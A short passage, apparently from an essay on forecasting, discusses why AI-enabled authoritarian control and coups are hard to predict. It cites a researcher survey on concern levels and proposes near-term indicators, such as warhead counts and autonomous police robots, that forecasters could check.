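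Surveys of opinion come closest to filling the gap. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, about 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This figure measures concern rather than likelihood, since a person can be extremely concerned about something she gives a 2% chance.

The shortage is partly due to the nature of the events. No country has ever had a decisive strategic advantage over all others, so forecasters have no past rate to start from. If a coup never happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 10% will both look right. Forecasters could learn more from smaller steps they can check within a few years, such as how many nuclear warheads China has in 2030, or whether any large country authorizes police robots to use force without a person's approval.
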